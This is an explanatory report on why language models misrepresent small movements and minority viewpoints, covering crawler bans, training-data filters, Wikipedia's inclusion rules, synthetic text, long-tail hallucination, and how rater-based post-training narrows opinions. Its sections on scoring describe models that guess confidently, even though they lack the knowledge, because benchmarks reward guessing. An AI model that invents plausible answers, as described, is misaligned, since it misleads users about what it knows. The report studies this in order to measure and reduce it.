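Later studies examined which sites bar AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 25.2 percent of the thousand most visited websites barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 10.6 percent of the top million. Among 3,668 news outlets, 58.0 percent of those rated politically neutral barred it, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites and 9.1 percent of misinformation sites barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers.

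These bans may give a small movement with its own website a relative advantage. The Lisbon community probably has nobody who thinks about robots.txt, so its site stays open to crawlers while a newspaper that once investigated it blocks them. The same goes for conspiracy theorists. In FineWeb, a widely used open corpus, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that bans caused the increase.

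People who publish on somebody else's platform don't control whether AI crawlers can collect their writing. Medium, which hosts blogs, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers, so even a blogger there who wants models to learn about an obscure philosophy is blocked. Older copies remain in training datasets, however. Over 20 percent of the text that FineWeb's educational subset took from the web before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl. A model may therefore represent a movement's views from 2019 better than its current ones.

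### Audits of the filters

Much of the web is advertising, menus, spam and pornography, so developers filter what they collect. One of C4's filters was a crude one that deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list includes "sex", so the filter would delete a page on what the Lisbon community teaches about sex before marriage.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its word blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, and the removed pages held 21 percent of the text. They sorted 100,000 of these pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations, including legislative debates about same-sex marriage. It also removed 42 percent of the pages that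 a statistical model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using such lists.

To filter web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI trained a classifier to score how closely each page resembled Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit, as opposed to random web pages. Pages that resembled the chosen sources counted as high quality. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose locations they could match with census data. Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The effects were modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and all the factors together explained about 14 percent of the variation in scores between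 schools.

Subject and style made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points. That penalty could matter for minority viewpoints, because adherents often explain a belief by describing how they came to hold it. The score was also no guide to accuracy, since articles from news outlets with good records for factual reporting scored about the same as articles from outlets with bad ones.

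Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, came closest to studying whose beliefs reach the training text. They collected 10.3 million websites where the owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, social roles and locations. Then they ran another page from each site through ten filters, six to assess quality and four to identify English. For most of the filters, they worked out whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, and whose would be lost if the developer removed the bottom tenth.

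The results for religion are mixed. A filter that scored pages by their statistical similarity to Wikipedia would have kept 19 percent of sites in a cluster about God and church, nearly twice the average. A set of rules about length, repetition and symbols removed only 16 percent of pages by self-described atheists, compared with 26 percent for individuals in general. Nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors.

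Genre and geography had clearer effects. A filter that favored pages similar to the ones Wikipedia cites kept 28 percent of news sites and, when set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, removed 21 percent of personal blogs. One of the English filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because pages from Eastern Asia often mix English with another language. The Lisbon community's English pages would run the same risk if they quoted the founder in Portuguese. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in a row, so the real losses could be larger or fall on different people.

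### Open corpora in 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3's developers published how many web pages remained after each stage:

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| After filters for spam, adult sites, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
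| Used in training | 3.15 billion |

About one page in 80 contributed something to the training text, though many of the rest were duplicates. Removing duplicates can help a small group. If 200 newspapers reprint one agency story about the Lisbon community, only one copy remains, and the story no longer outnumbers the community's own account. But if 200 journalists write their own stories, all 200 remain, as do thousands of separately written introductions to Catholicism.

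After that, the developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and repeated some of the best pages. Their examples of good text were mostly conversations with chat models and plain-language explanations from Reddit. A sermon or manifesto may score badly by that standard, however well it represents its author's views. The developers also considered a source for pretraining only if it was large enough to affect the model's abilities, which would rule out any small movement's library. They kept valuable small sources for a later stage of training.

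Other developers make different filtering choices, or inherit them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model designed for outside audit. Its developers combined existing corpora, relied on the filters earlier teams had applied, and then kept only the quarter of FineWeb's educational subset that scored highest for educational value. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cleaning most of the text with simple rules, out of concern that classifiers would add biases of their own. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus that keeps toxic pages in a separate subset for researchers to study. The JoyAI team added a classifier for sensitive content and had a language model score every page for qualities that include factual accuracy and safety. A sincere account of a miracle might score poorly for accuracy, even though it is good evidence of what believers think.

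Strict filtering may be unnecessary. Mohri and colleagues trained models on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) eventually did best with unfiltered text. The researchers tested how well the models predicted three collections of ordinary English and didn't test how well they described rare views. Still, if developers of much larger models find the same, they will have less reason to discard unusual pages.

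### Wikipedia's rules on inclusion

Wikipedia provides only 0.04 percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, but developers have also used it to choose other web pages. OpenAI used it as a model of good writing for GPT-3, and for its first LLaMA model, Meta favored pages that resembled those Wikipedia cites. Wikipedia's rules on what to include can therefore affect which other pages reach a corpus.

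Three of these rules matter for small movements. Under the notability guideline, a subject normally gets its own article only if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth, so the Lisbon community's own book and newsletter don't count. The due weight rule requires editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many people believe it. A view held by a tiny minority may get no mention in a general article. The fringe theories guideline allows editors to describe ideas that depart sharply from the mainstream of their field, but not to make them look more accepted than they are.

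There is a good case for these rules. Volunteers cannot check claims that only a movement's own members have published, and without the requirement for independent sources, any group could write itself a flattering entry. The rule on weight also stops enthusiasts from filling the vaccine article with their own theories.

Critics argue that independent coverage is a poor measure of whether a movement deserves description, since journalists may, for example, notice a small religion only when someone sues it. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and that an Anglo-American perspective dominates the site. Seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most are American presidents.

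Wikipedia's rules work best where sources are plentiful. A general article can omit a minority view without much harm if the view has its own article. A movement too obscure for its own article and too marginal for the general one is left out entirely. An encyclopedia can reasonably accept that gap, since its editors have no reliable way to fill it. The omission is harder to justify when a developer uses Wikipedia as the standard for selecting other web pages, because the developer could have kept the movement's own pages and let the model learn from them what members say they believe.

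### Few adherents, much text

The number of people who hold a view does not reliably predict how much text about it reaches a corpus. In C4, Dodge and colleagues counted words with a positive or negative tone in paragraphs that mention particular groups. They found 3.4 million near "Jewish" and 1.2 million near "Arab", although there are far more Arabs than Jews. They also estimated that Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 0.03 percent as many of C4's pages as the United States. Nigerians can host their sites abroad, so that figure exaggerates the gap.

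Effective altruism is a small movement whose supporters write a great deal online. They try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In May 2026 a contributor to one of the movement's forums asked seven leading models, in ten configurations, two questions. The first question was where the model would donate if it had money to spare. Five of the ten answers followed the movement's principles, and two of those five named it. Two more drew favorably on its ideas or organizations, such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The other three still ranked effective global health charities first or second. The second question was about the morally best jobs, and seven answers followed the movement's principles.

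The contributor later added that the results depended on the prompt more than expected. When the prompt didn't tell the models to pick an answer, they usually hedged on the question about jobs. The contributor's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked three free chat models about money in her own words. The influence of effective altruism was weaker in their answers but still visible. Another contributor told Gemini about taking a child to the hospital and wanting to help less fortunate parents, and saw no trace of effective altruism in the answers.

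The volume of text is one possible explanation. One commenter argued that people rarely discuss where to give money without already having a cause in mind, so this movement may have written much of the good material on how to choose one. The models would then be giving the most common answer to an unusual question. The models might also have responded to cues that a supporter was asking, such as the wording, the user's location in the San Francisco Bay Area or saved settings. Another user got similar answers through an interface without personal settings, which makes the settings a less likely cause but doesn't rule out the wording.

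Sympathetic developers could have trained the models to answer this way, but the contributor doubted it, because the tendency was no stronger in Claude than in ChatGPT or Gemini. The contributor preferred to think that the movement's answers to some broad moral questions had become a kind of common sense. A test of two prompts can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a view with few adherents can be prominent in models' answers, at least to some questions.

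### When critics write most of the text

A training corpus may contain plenty of text about a disliked group but very little written by the group itself. Suppose the Lisbon community's website contributes 20 pages to a corpus, while a court case against the community produces 300 separate news stories and former members write 50 blog posts. A model would then learn the community's beliefs largely from people who reject them or are reporting an accusation. Quality filters can increase this imbalance, since several of those that Lucy and colleagues tested strongly favored news sites. Wikipedia's preference for independent sources can also increase it.

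Critics are sometimes right, and former members may know things that a group hides. But a model trained mostly on their writing could describe the group in a way that no current member would recognize.

Evidence from real corpora is indirect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for words that appear unusually often alongside group names on strongly partisan sites in FineWeb. The words found with "transgender" included "people" and "rights" on left-leaning sites, and "children" and "school" on right-leaning ones. In C4, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in articles from The New York Times and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera. How a corpus portrays a group therefore depends on which publications it includes. Neither study measured what share of the text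 about a group came from its critics.

### Text written by models

People publish what chat models write, crawlers copy it, and later models learn from it. C4 already contained computer-generated text. Its largest source was Google's patent site, and software had translated some of those patents into English. Computer-generated text is much more common now. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generated content made up about 30 percent of the internet in 2025.

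Researchers worry about a feedback loop when models learn from other models' output. A model's output contains common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so the next model sees the rare ones less often and produces them less often in turn. The resulting decline in a model's performance is called model collapse. Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of the ideas in circulation, possibly towards inaccurate ones.

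Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used small, old models to simulate the loop in which models train on model-generated text. They divided a set of Wikipedia text at random among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round. After each of ten rounds, they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words of a real text. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four copies did best, and with a larger model and more text the best number was sixteen. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round slowed the decline but did not remove the advantage of several models.

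Hodel and West conclude that a variety of models, including some that serve minority communities, could protect knowledge. But their copies differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they were trained on, and perplexity does not measure whether any particular idea survived. Models trained separately on Catholic, Buddhist and secular writing, for example, might behave differently.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that small communities will suffer first. They have little human writing online, so generated text can easily outweigh it, and cheap chat models give them a reason to produce more generated text. Software that removes such text could also mistakenly delete unusual human writing. In a preliminary illustration, they used GPT-2, a 2019 model, to generate sentences in several languages and added these to real ones. The languages became more alike, and Swedish and Polish changed most.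 This work concerns languages, and applying it to religions or philosophies requires a further inference.

They also report the case against alarm. In some experiments, models stabilize after several rounds. The most dramatic collapses occur when researchers replace all the human text, whereas on the real web it accumulates alongside the generated text. Repeated training on generated text might even remove errors, since people make many different mistakes and each one may be rare. Jarvis and colleagues reply that reassurance based on abundant human text does not help communities that have little of it. That limited point seems right, but the evidence on both sides comes mostly from theory and small experiments. Researchers have observed a large amount of generated text on the web, but they have not shown that it has made any minority viewpoint disappear from a commercial chat model.

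### Counting mentions

If a corpus is open, anyone can search it for a movement's name, and such counts matter because models tend to make more mistakes about subjects that they have rarely seen. Dodge and colleagues used 22 search patterns for words related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. To find out whether the list of bad words hit some of them harder, they used pointwise mutual information:

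PMI = log (share of pages that mention the term and were removed ÷ (share that mention it × share removed))

Suppose a filter removes 80,000 of a million pages, and 1,000 of the million mention a certain religion. If removal were unrelated to the religion, the filter should remove about 80 of those 1,000. If it removes 240, the ratio of actual to expected removals is 3, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of that ratio, is positive. A PMI of zero means the filter removed as many of these pages as expected, and a negative PMI means it removed fewer.

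Counts of how often a viewpoint is named in the training text are unreliable because names can have other meanings. Most results of a search for "Friends" have nothing to do with Quakers, and a search for "antinatalism" finds older texts about population control. A count also doesn't distinguish statements of a belief from attacks on it, so somebody has to read a sample to find out whether adherents or critics wrote the texts.

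Even an accurate count of the viewpoints in a corpus doesn't show what a model learned from them. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions to a model trained on C4, and it associated "Jewish" with good qualities more often than it did "Arab", which matches the tone of the corpus. They acknowledge that they didn't show that the corpus caused this difference. To show that, researchers would have to change the text, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed.

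Outsiders who can pay for the training could use a small open model to test whether the volume of effective altruist writing explains the movement's prominence in models' answers. They could train two copies, one with the movement's writing and one without, give both the same post-training, and ask each where it would donate money. They cannot run this test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or even count the movement's mentions in the training text, because the developers have not published their corpora.

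## How rarity turns into error

A model can retain almost nothing about a viewpoint even when text about it appears in the training corpus, because retention depends largely on how often the same information recurs.

Albert Einstein's birth year appears in thousands of pretraining documents, and each appearance reinforces it until the model assigns nearly all the probability to "1879" after words such as "Einstein was born in". The birth year of the Lisbon community's founder might appear once, on the community's own website. One appearance changes the model very little, and later training on unrelated text can undo the change because it adjusts the same internal numbers.

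The model has still processed many other biographies. It has learned from them that a year usually follows "was born in", and that someone who wrote a religious book in the 1970s was probably born between about 1910 and 1950. So it spreads its probability over about forty years, and when a user asks for the birth year, it produces one of them. The answer reads as smoothly as the one about Einstein. Researchers call this kind of plausible falsehood a hallucination.

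### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of repetition. The "long tail" is the many facts and subjects that each appear only a few times in the training text. The researchers took trivia questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They used software to find mentions of people, places and things in five corpora, then counted the documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence.

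The count is rough. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when the count was about ten documents, and more than 55 percent when it was about 10,000. People who could read the necessary background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

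Counting only the documents that mentioned Dante, or only those that mentioned Florence, predicted accuracy less well. Where question and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted it. This suggests that how often a small movement's name appears is a poor guide to what a model has learned about it. The name could appear in thousands of training documents, and the model could still be wrong about the movement's teaching on marriage if hardly any of those documents discuss marriage.

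To test whether repetition causes recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that paired those questions with their answers, and trained a second model on the rest. This removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many such documents. The two models hardly differed on questions with few, because the first had mostly failed those too. Having less training made the second model slightly worse in general, but that can't explain why its accuracy fell so much more on the common facts.

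Larger models did better. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. On rare questions, accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. The researchers extended that trend to estimate that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on rare questions, although their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. The trend is based on 2022 models trained on the same corpus, so it is a weak guide to later models.

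A bigger general corpus would also help less than one might expect. The five corpora came from different collection efforts, but facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another broad sample of the web will therefore mostly add documents about well-covered subjects like Dante. Kandpal and colleagues did not test adding a targeted source, such as a small movement's own library.

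### Popular and obscure subjects

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) approached the problem through popularity, which researchers can estimate without access to the training text. They wrote roughly 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general topics. They ranked the subjects of each type by popularity, using votes or page views where available. The "head" is the most popular subjects, which together account for a third of the total popularity. The "torso" accounts for the next third and the "tail" for the rest. More than 99.9 percent of films fall in the tail.

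The researchers told the models to answer "unsure" when they were not confident. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong.

| Model and subjects | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or blank | Wrong when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40% | 23% | 36% | 37% |
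| GPT-4, torso | 33% | 20% | 47% | 37% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19% | 16% | 65% | 46% |
| Llama 2, head | 16% | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| Llama 2, torso | 13% | 33% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 2, tail | 6% | 39% | 55% | 86% |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones, because it declined to answer far more often. But when it did answer, it was more likely to be wrong. Llama 2 declined about as often whatever the subject, so it gave more wrong answers as the subjects became more obscure.

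The popularity of the attribute in the question made no consistent difference. A model could usually answer an unusual question about a famous subject. If the same holds for viewpoints, a model should do better with an unusual question about Catholicism than with a basic one about the Lisbon community.

People also ask chatbots about many subjects that no encyclopedia covers. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted nearly 8,000 names of people, places, products and other subjects from real chatbot conversations, and 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each subject. They then used Min and colleagues' method to split the paragraphs into small claims and checked those claims against pages from a web search.

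The study also used a stricter score, which counts an answer as a success only if every claim in it is correct. On this score, all eight models did much worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. On the 5,891 subjects that the five most precise models all attempted, the sources supported 95 percent of GPT-4o's claims, but fewer than 40 percent of its answers were free of errors, because a typical answer contained more than 25 claims.

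The checking software may account for part of the Wikipedia gap. Between 19 and 26 percent of the claims it marked as unsupported were not mistakes, and these false alarms could be more common when the search finds little about a subject. But the researchers also dropped subjects for which they found no usable web pages, so the test excluded the subjects models probably do worst on.

Models that could search the web lost less accuracy on rare subjects than models that could not. Of the four models that the researchers tested with search on and off, three did better with it on, while Perplexity's Sonar-Large did better with it off. Even with search, Cohere's Command R models were less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page.

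All of these models are obsolete, and their scores don't show how often a current model is wrong about an obscure subject. A newer test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), separates two kinds of error that the older scores combine. It first checks whether an answer fits the general description of its subject, and it checks the details only if the answer passes. For a small religion, an answer that describes a different group would fail the first check, and one that describes the right group but names the wrong founder would fail the second.

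### A statistical floor on errors

The goal of pretraining itself leads language models to make some things up. Kalai and Vempala proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), using a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed.

If a corpus contains 1,000 statements of fact about a movement, and 300 of them each report a fact that appears nowhere else in the corpus, the corpus has probably missed many more facts. Turing's method estimates that in new text of the same kind, about 300 in every 1,000 statements would report a fact that the corpus lacks.

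A model that predicts such text well must therefore give about 30 percent of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data. It has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false. For example, only one of 365 possible birthdays for a founder is correct. Nearly all of that 30 percent goes to false statements, so the model generates a falsehood about 30 percent of the time.

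The 300 one-off facts are a measure of what the corpus lacks. The proof doesn't imply that the model will get those 300 facts wrong, and a model with a perfect memory could recall them all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In simplified form:

error rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − correction terms

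share seen once = facts that appear exactly once ÷ all statements of fact in the training text

The denominator counts every statement, including repeats. If the movement had 1,000 different facts, with 300 stated once and 700 stated ten times each, there would be 7,300 statements and the share would be only about 4 percent.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern allows a model to work out one from the others.
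- Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from the possible ones, and only one way to write it.
- The training text contains no errors, and its statements are independent samples from the same mix of questions that the model will later face.
- The model is well calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text. Any shortfall is the "miscalibration" in the formula.

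Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors than the formula gives, because real training text contains mistakes and states the same fact in many ways.

One of the theorem's correction terms depends on the number of statements, and for 1,000 statements it comes to about 240 percentage points. At that size the theorem guarantees nothing, and the figure of 30 percent is only an informal illustration. The term falls to about 12 points for a million statements and 1.5 points for 100 million. A firm guarantee is therefore possible for a huge class of facts, such as the birthdays of everyone mentioned on the web, but not for a single movement.

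The floor also applies only to models that predict text well and haven't yet had post-training. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would never invent anything, but it would predict text poorly. The theory also leaves many errors above the floor unexplained. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear several times, yet BLOOM missed about three quarters of the questions that had around ten relevant documents. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to store much more than any particular set of facts.

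Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on text they controlled. They trained simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from zero to 100 percent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about zero to about 50 percent. They then trained four small language models on invented biographies, and these also made up less when fewer facts appeared only once.

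They also found that repetition reduced invention. In one of the small models, showing 5 percent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut invention by about 40 percent. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chat models, repetition cut invention by only 8 to 10 percent, and only when it came at the start of training. Removing duplicate pages from a corpus may therefore increase invention, since it can leave the facts in a widely reprinted story appearing only once.

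Developers could deliberately repeat a small movement's texts in the training data, but Miao and Kearns warn that a model might then bring up the repeated material where it doesn't belong. They also note that they tested only structured biographical facts.

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model gives its best guess at the founder's birth year a 30 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so a developer who wants a high score does better with a model that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

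They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses one point, the guess about the founder has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model scores higher by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent, or above 90 percent if the penalty is nine points.

A scoring rule that rewards guessing does the most damage on rare subjects, because models are most often unsure about them. Kalai and colleagues argue that such rules give models an incentive to guess, but they did not measure how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive. Post-training can also make a model guess less. In Sun and colleagues' test, the pretrained LLaMA-13B almost never abstained, while Vicuna-13B, a version of it with further training on conversations, abstained 28 percent of the time. Wrong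 answers fell from 84 to 63 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 14 to 9 percent. Inviting a model to answer "unsure" can also reduce errors. When the researchers removed that invitation, ChatGPT's rate of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points.

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. The firm Artificial Analysis tracks this with a test of factual knowledge on more than 40 topics, which models must answer without searching the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one when the test began. The accompanying paper, also called *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes a main score that penalizes wrong guesses, and a separate "hallucination rate":

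hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions that the model did not answer correctly

In November 2026, this rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the firm's figures were 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

These differences do not reflect how much the models know. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1 percent.

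For an obscure movement, the tendency to guess could matter more than knowledge. Suppose two models can each answer only 10 of 100 questions about the Lisbon community, and that they guess on the rest at the two extreme rates above:

| Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 10 | 53 | 37 |
| 4% | 10 | 4 | 86 |

The second model is much safer to trust but leaves most of the questions unanswered. It is still useful, though more so to a reader who then visits the community's website than to one who gives up.

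The example assumes that a model guesses at the same rate on every subject, which may be too optimistic. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models detected a larger share of false statements on topics where they could give more correct answers. So a model may be worst at noticing its false statements on the subjects where it makes them most often. AA-Omniscience can't settle this, because its designers chose questions for their relevance to industries and academic disciplines, not to compare common facts with rare ones.

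### Errors on facts the model has learned

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned the fact. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, put the same questions to a small Llama 2 chat model in several wordings and studied the facts it got right in one wording and wrong in another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. Given the prompt "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it answered that this was not clear from the biographical information.

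The researchers sorted 200 of these failures into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. The mix was nearly the same for obscure subjects as for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had over a million views a year. The model failed slightly more often on less popular facts, but the failures seem to come partly from a process unrelated to rarity. In the model's intermediate calculations, the correct word reached the top of its internal ranking in about 31 percent of failed attempts, compared with 78 percent of successful ones. In most failures, then, the model had stored the fact but didn't retrieve it.

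Anyone who tests a model on a minority viewpoint should ask each question in several ways. If the model describes Benatar's asymmetry correctly when a question is worded one way and wrongly when it is worded another, training it on more text about Benatar may not fix the error.

### From facts to doctrines

Nearly all of this research concerns names, dates, places and similar details. WildHallucinations comes closest to testing ideas, since its subjects include Salic law and Olbers' paradox, but it groups its published scores into domains such as people, finance and computing. Kandpal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend beyond short factual questions.

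Doctrines may behave differently. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only if they appear in its training data, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. The statistical floor applies only to arbitrary facts, and a viewpoint contains both kinds. Once a model has learned that Benatar thinks coming into existence is always a harm, it can infer that he objects to having children even in rich and peaceful countries. But his opposition to a legal ban on having children doesn't follow from that view, so the model has to learn it separately.

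Many doctrinal questions also have few possible answers. Whether a religion baptizes infants, for example, is a yes-or-no question, so a model that guesses will often be right. One of the correction terms in Kalai and colleagues' formula grows as the number of wrong answers shrinks, and for a yes-or-no question it cancels the floor on the error rate. A test made up of such questions would therefore overstate a model's knowledge of rare doctrines.

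A model that has seen little about a view may also fill the gaps with doctrines from a related, better-known one. Suppose the Lisbon community shares most of its teachings with Spiritism, a much larger movement whose followers try to communicate with the dead, but forbids such attempts. A model trained on 20 pages about the community and many thousands about Spiritism might say that the community holds séances. Most of its answer would be correct, because the two movements agree on most things, but it would be wrong about the teaching that sets the community apart. A reader who knew something about Spiritism would find this error especially convincing.

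Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, whose later novel of the same name is much more famous. This is one mistake about a title, and the researchers did not count how often wrong answers belonged to a better-known namesake. Neither they, nor Kandpal and colleagues, nor Zhao and colleagues tested whether models blend doctrines, so their results make such blending plausible but don't confirm it.

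Researchers could test for blending fairly simply. They could ask members of the small group to list, say, 40 points on which it differs from the larger movement, and write four possible answers for each: the group's own, the larger movement's, and two that neither holds. If a model gets 24 points wrong and its errors are random, about eight of them should match the larger movement. If 20 match, blending is the likely explanation. To check the cause, researchers could retrain a small open model without the larger movement's documents and see whether the errors about séances disappear.

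## How post-training and written rules shape disagreement

A chat model can learn several views on a question during pretraining and still give nearly every user the same one. If it can explain antinatalism on request but always answers that having children is good, the cause is more likely post-training than a gap in what it learned. A model that wrongly attributes séances to the Lisbon community, however, probably never learned the community's teaching.

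### How ratings narrow a spread of opinions

Suppose a survey asks whether having a child is morally good, neutral or wrong, and people split 60, 30 and 10 percent. A pretrained model that had learned this split perfectly would give the three answers in roughly those proportions if asked many times.

In a common form of post-training, raters compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Further training then makes the chat model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the chat model can start to produce strange text that scores well.

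Assume that the raters split 60, 30 and 10 like everyone else, and that each picks the answer matching their own view, or picks at random if neither does. "Good" then beats "neutral" in 65 percent of comparisons, because it wins the 60 percent who agree with it and half of the 10 percent who agree with neither. It beats "wrong" in 75 percent. "Good" therefore gets the highest score, and training changes the probabilities roughly as follows:

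new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ strength of the penalty)

| | Good | Neutral | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public, the raters and the pretrained model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After training with a strong penalty | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| After training with a penalty one-fifth as strong | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| After training with no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the antinatalist answer disappears even though no rater is prejudiced against antinatalists. This happens because the raters only choose the better answer, and nothing in the procedure rewards the model for matching the share of people who hold each view. If the raters differ from the public, the model may even learn to give an answer that most of the public rejects.

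In the example, each answer states only one view. Raters might instead prefer an answer that explains all three, and training would then favor that one. The model would give almost the same answer every time, but that answer would include the minority view. Narrow output is therefore harmful only if the favored answer leaves out the disagreement.

### Matching public opinion

The best-known measurement of this narrowing is now history. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys to nine models, all long obsolete. They recorded the probability that a model gave each option and compared this spread with the public's answers. Their measure, representativeness, is:

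R = average over all questions of [1 − W(M, P) ÷ (N − 1)]

M is the model's distribution of answers, P is the public's, and N is the number of options, not counting refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much probability moves and how many steps it moves along the scale. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly.

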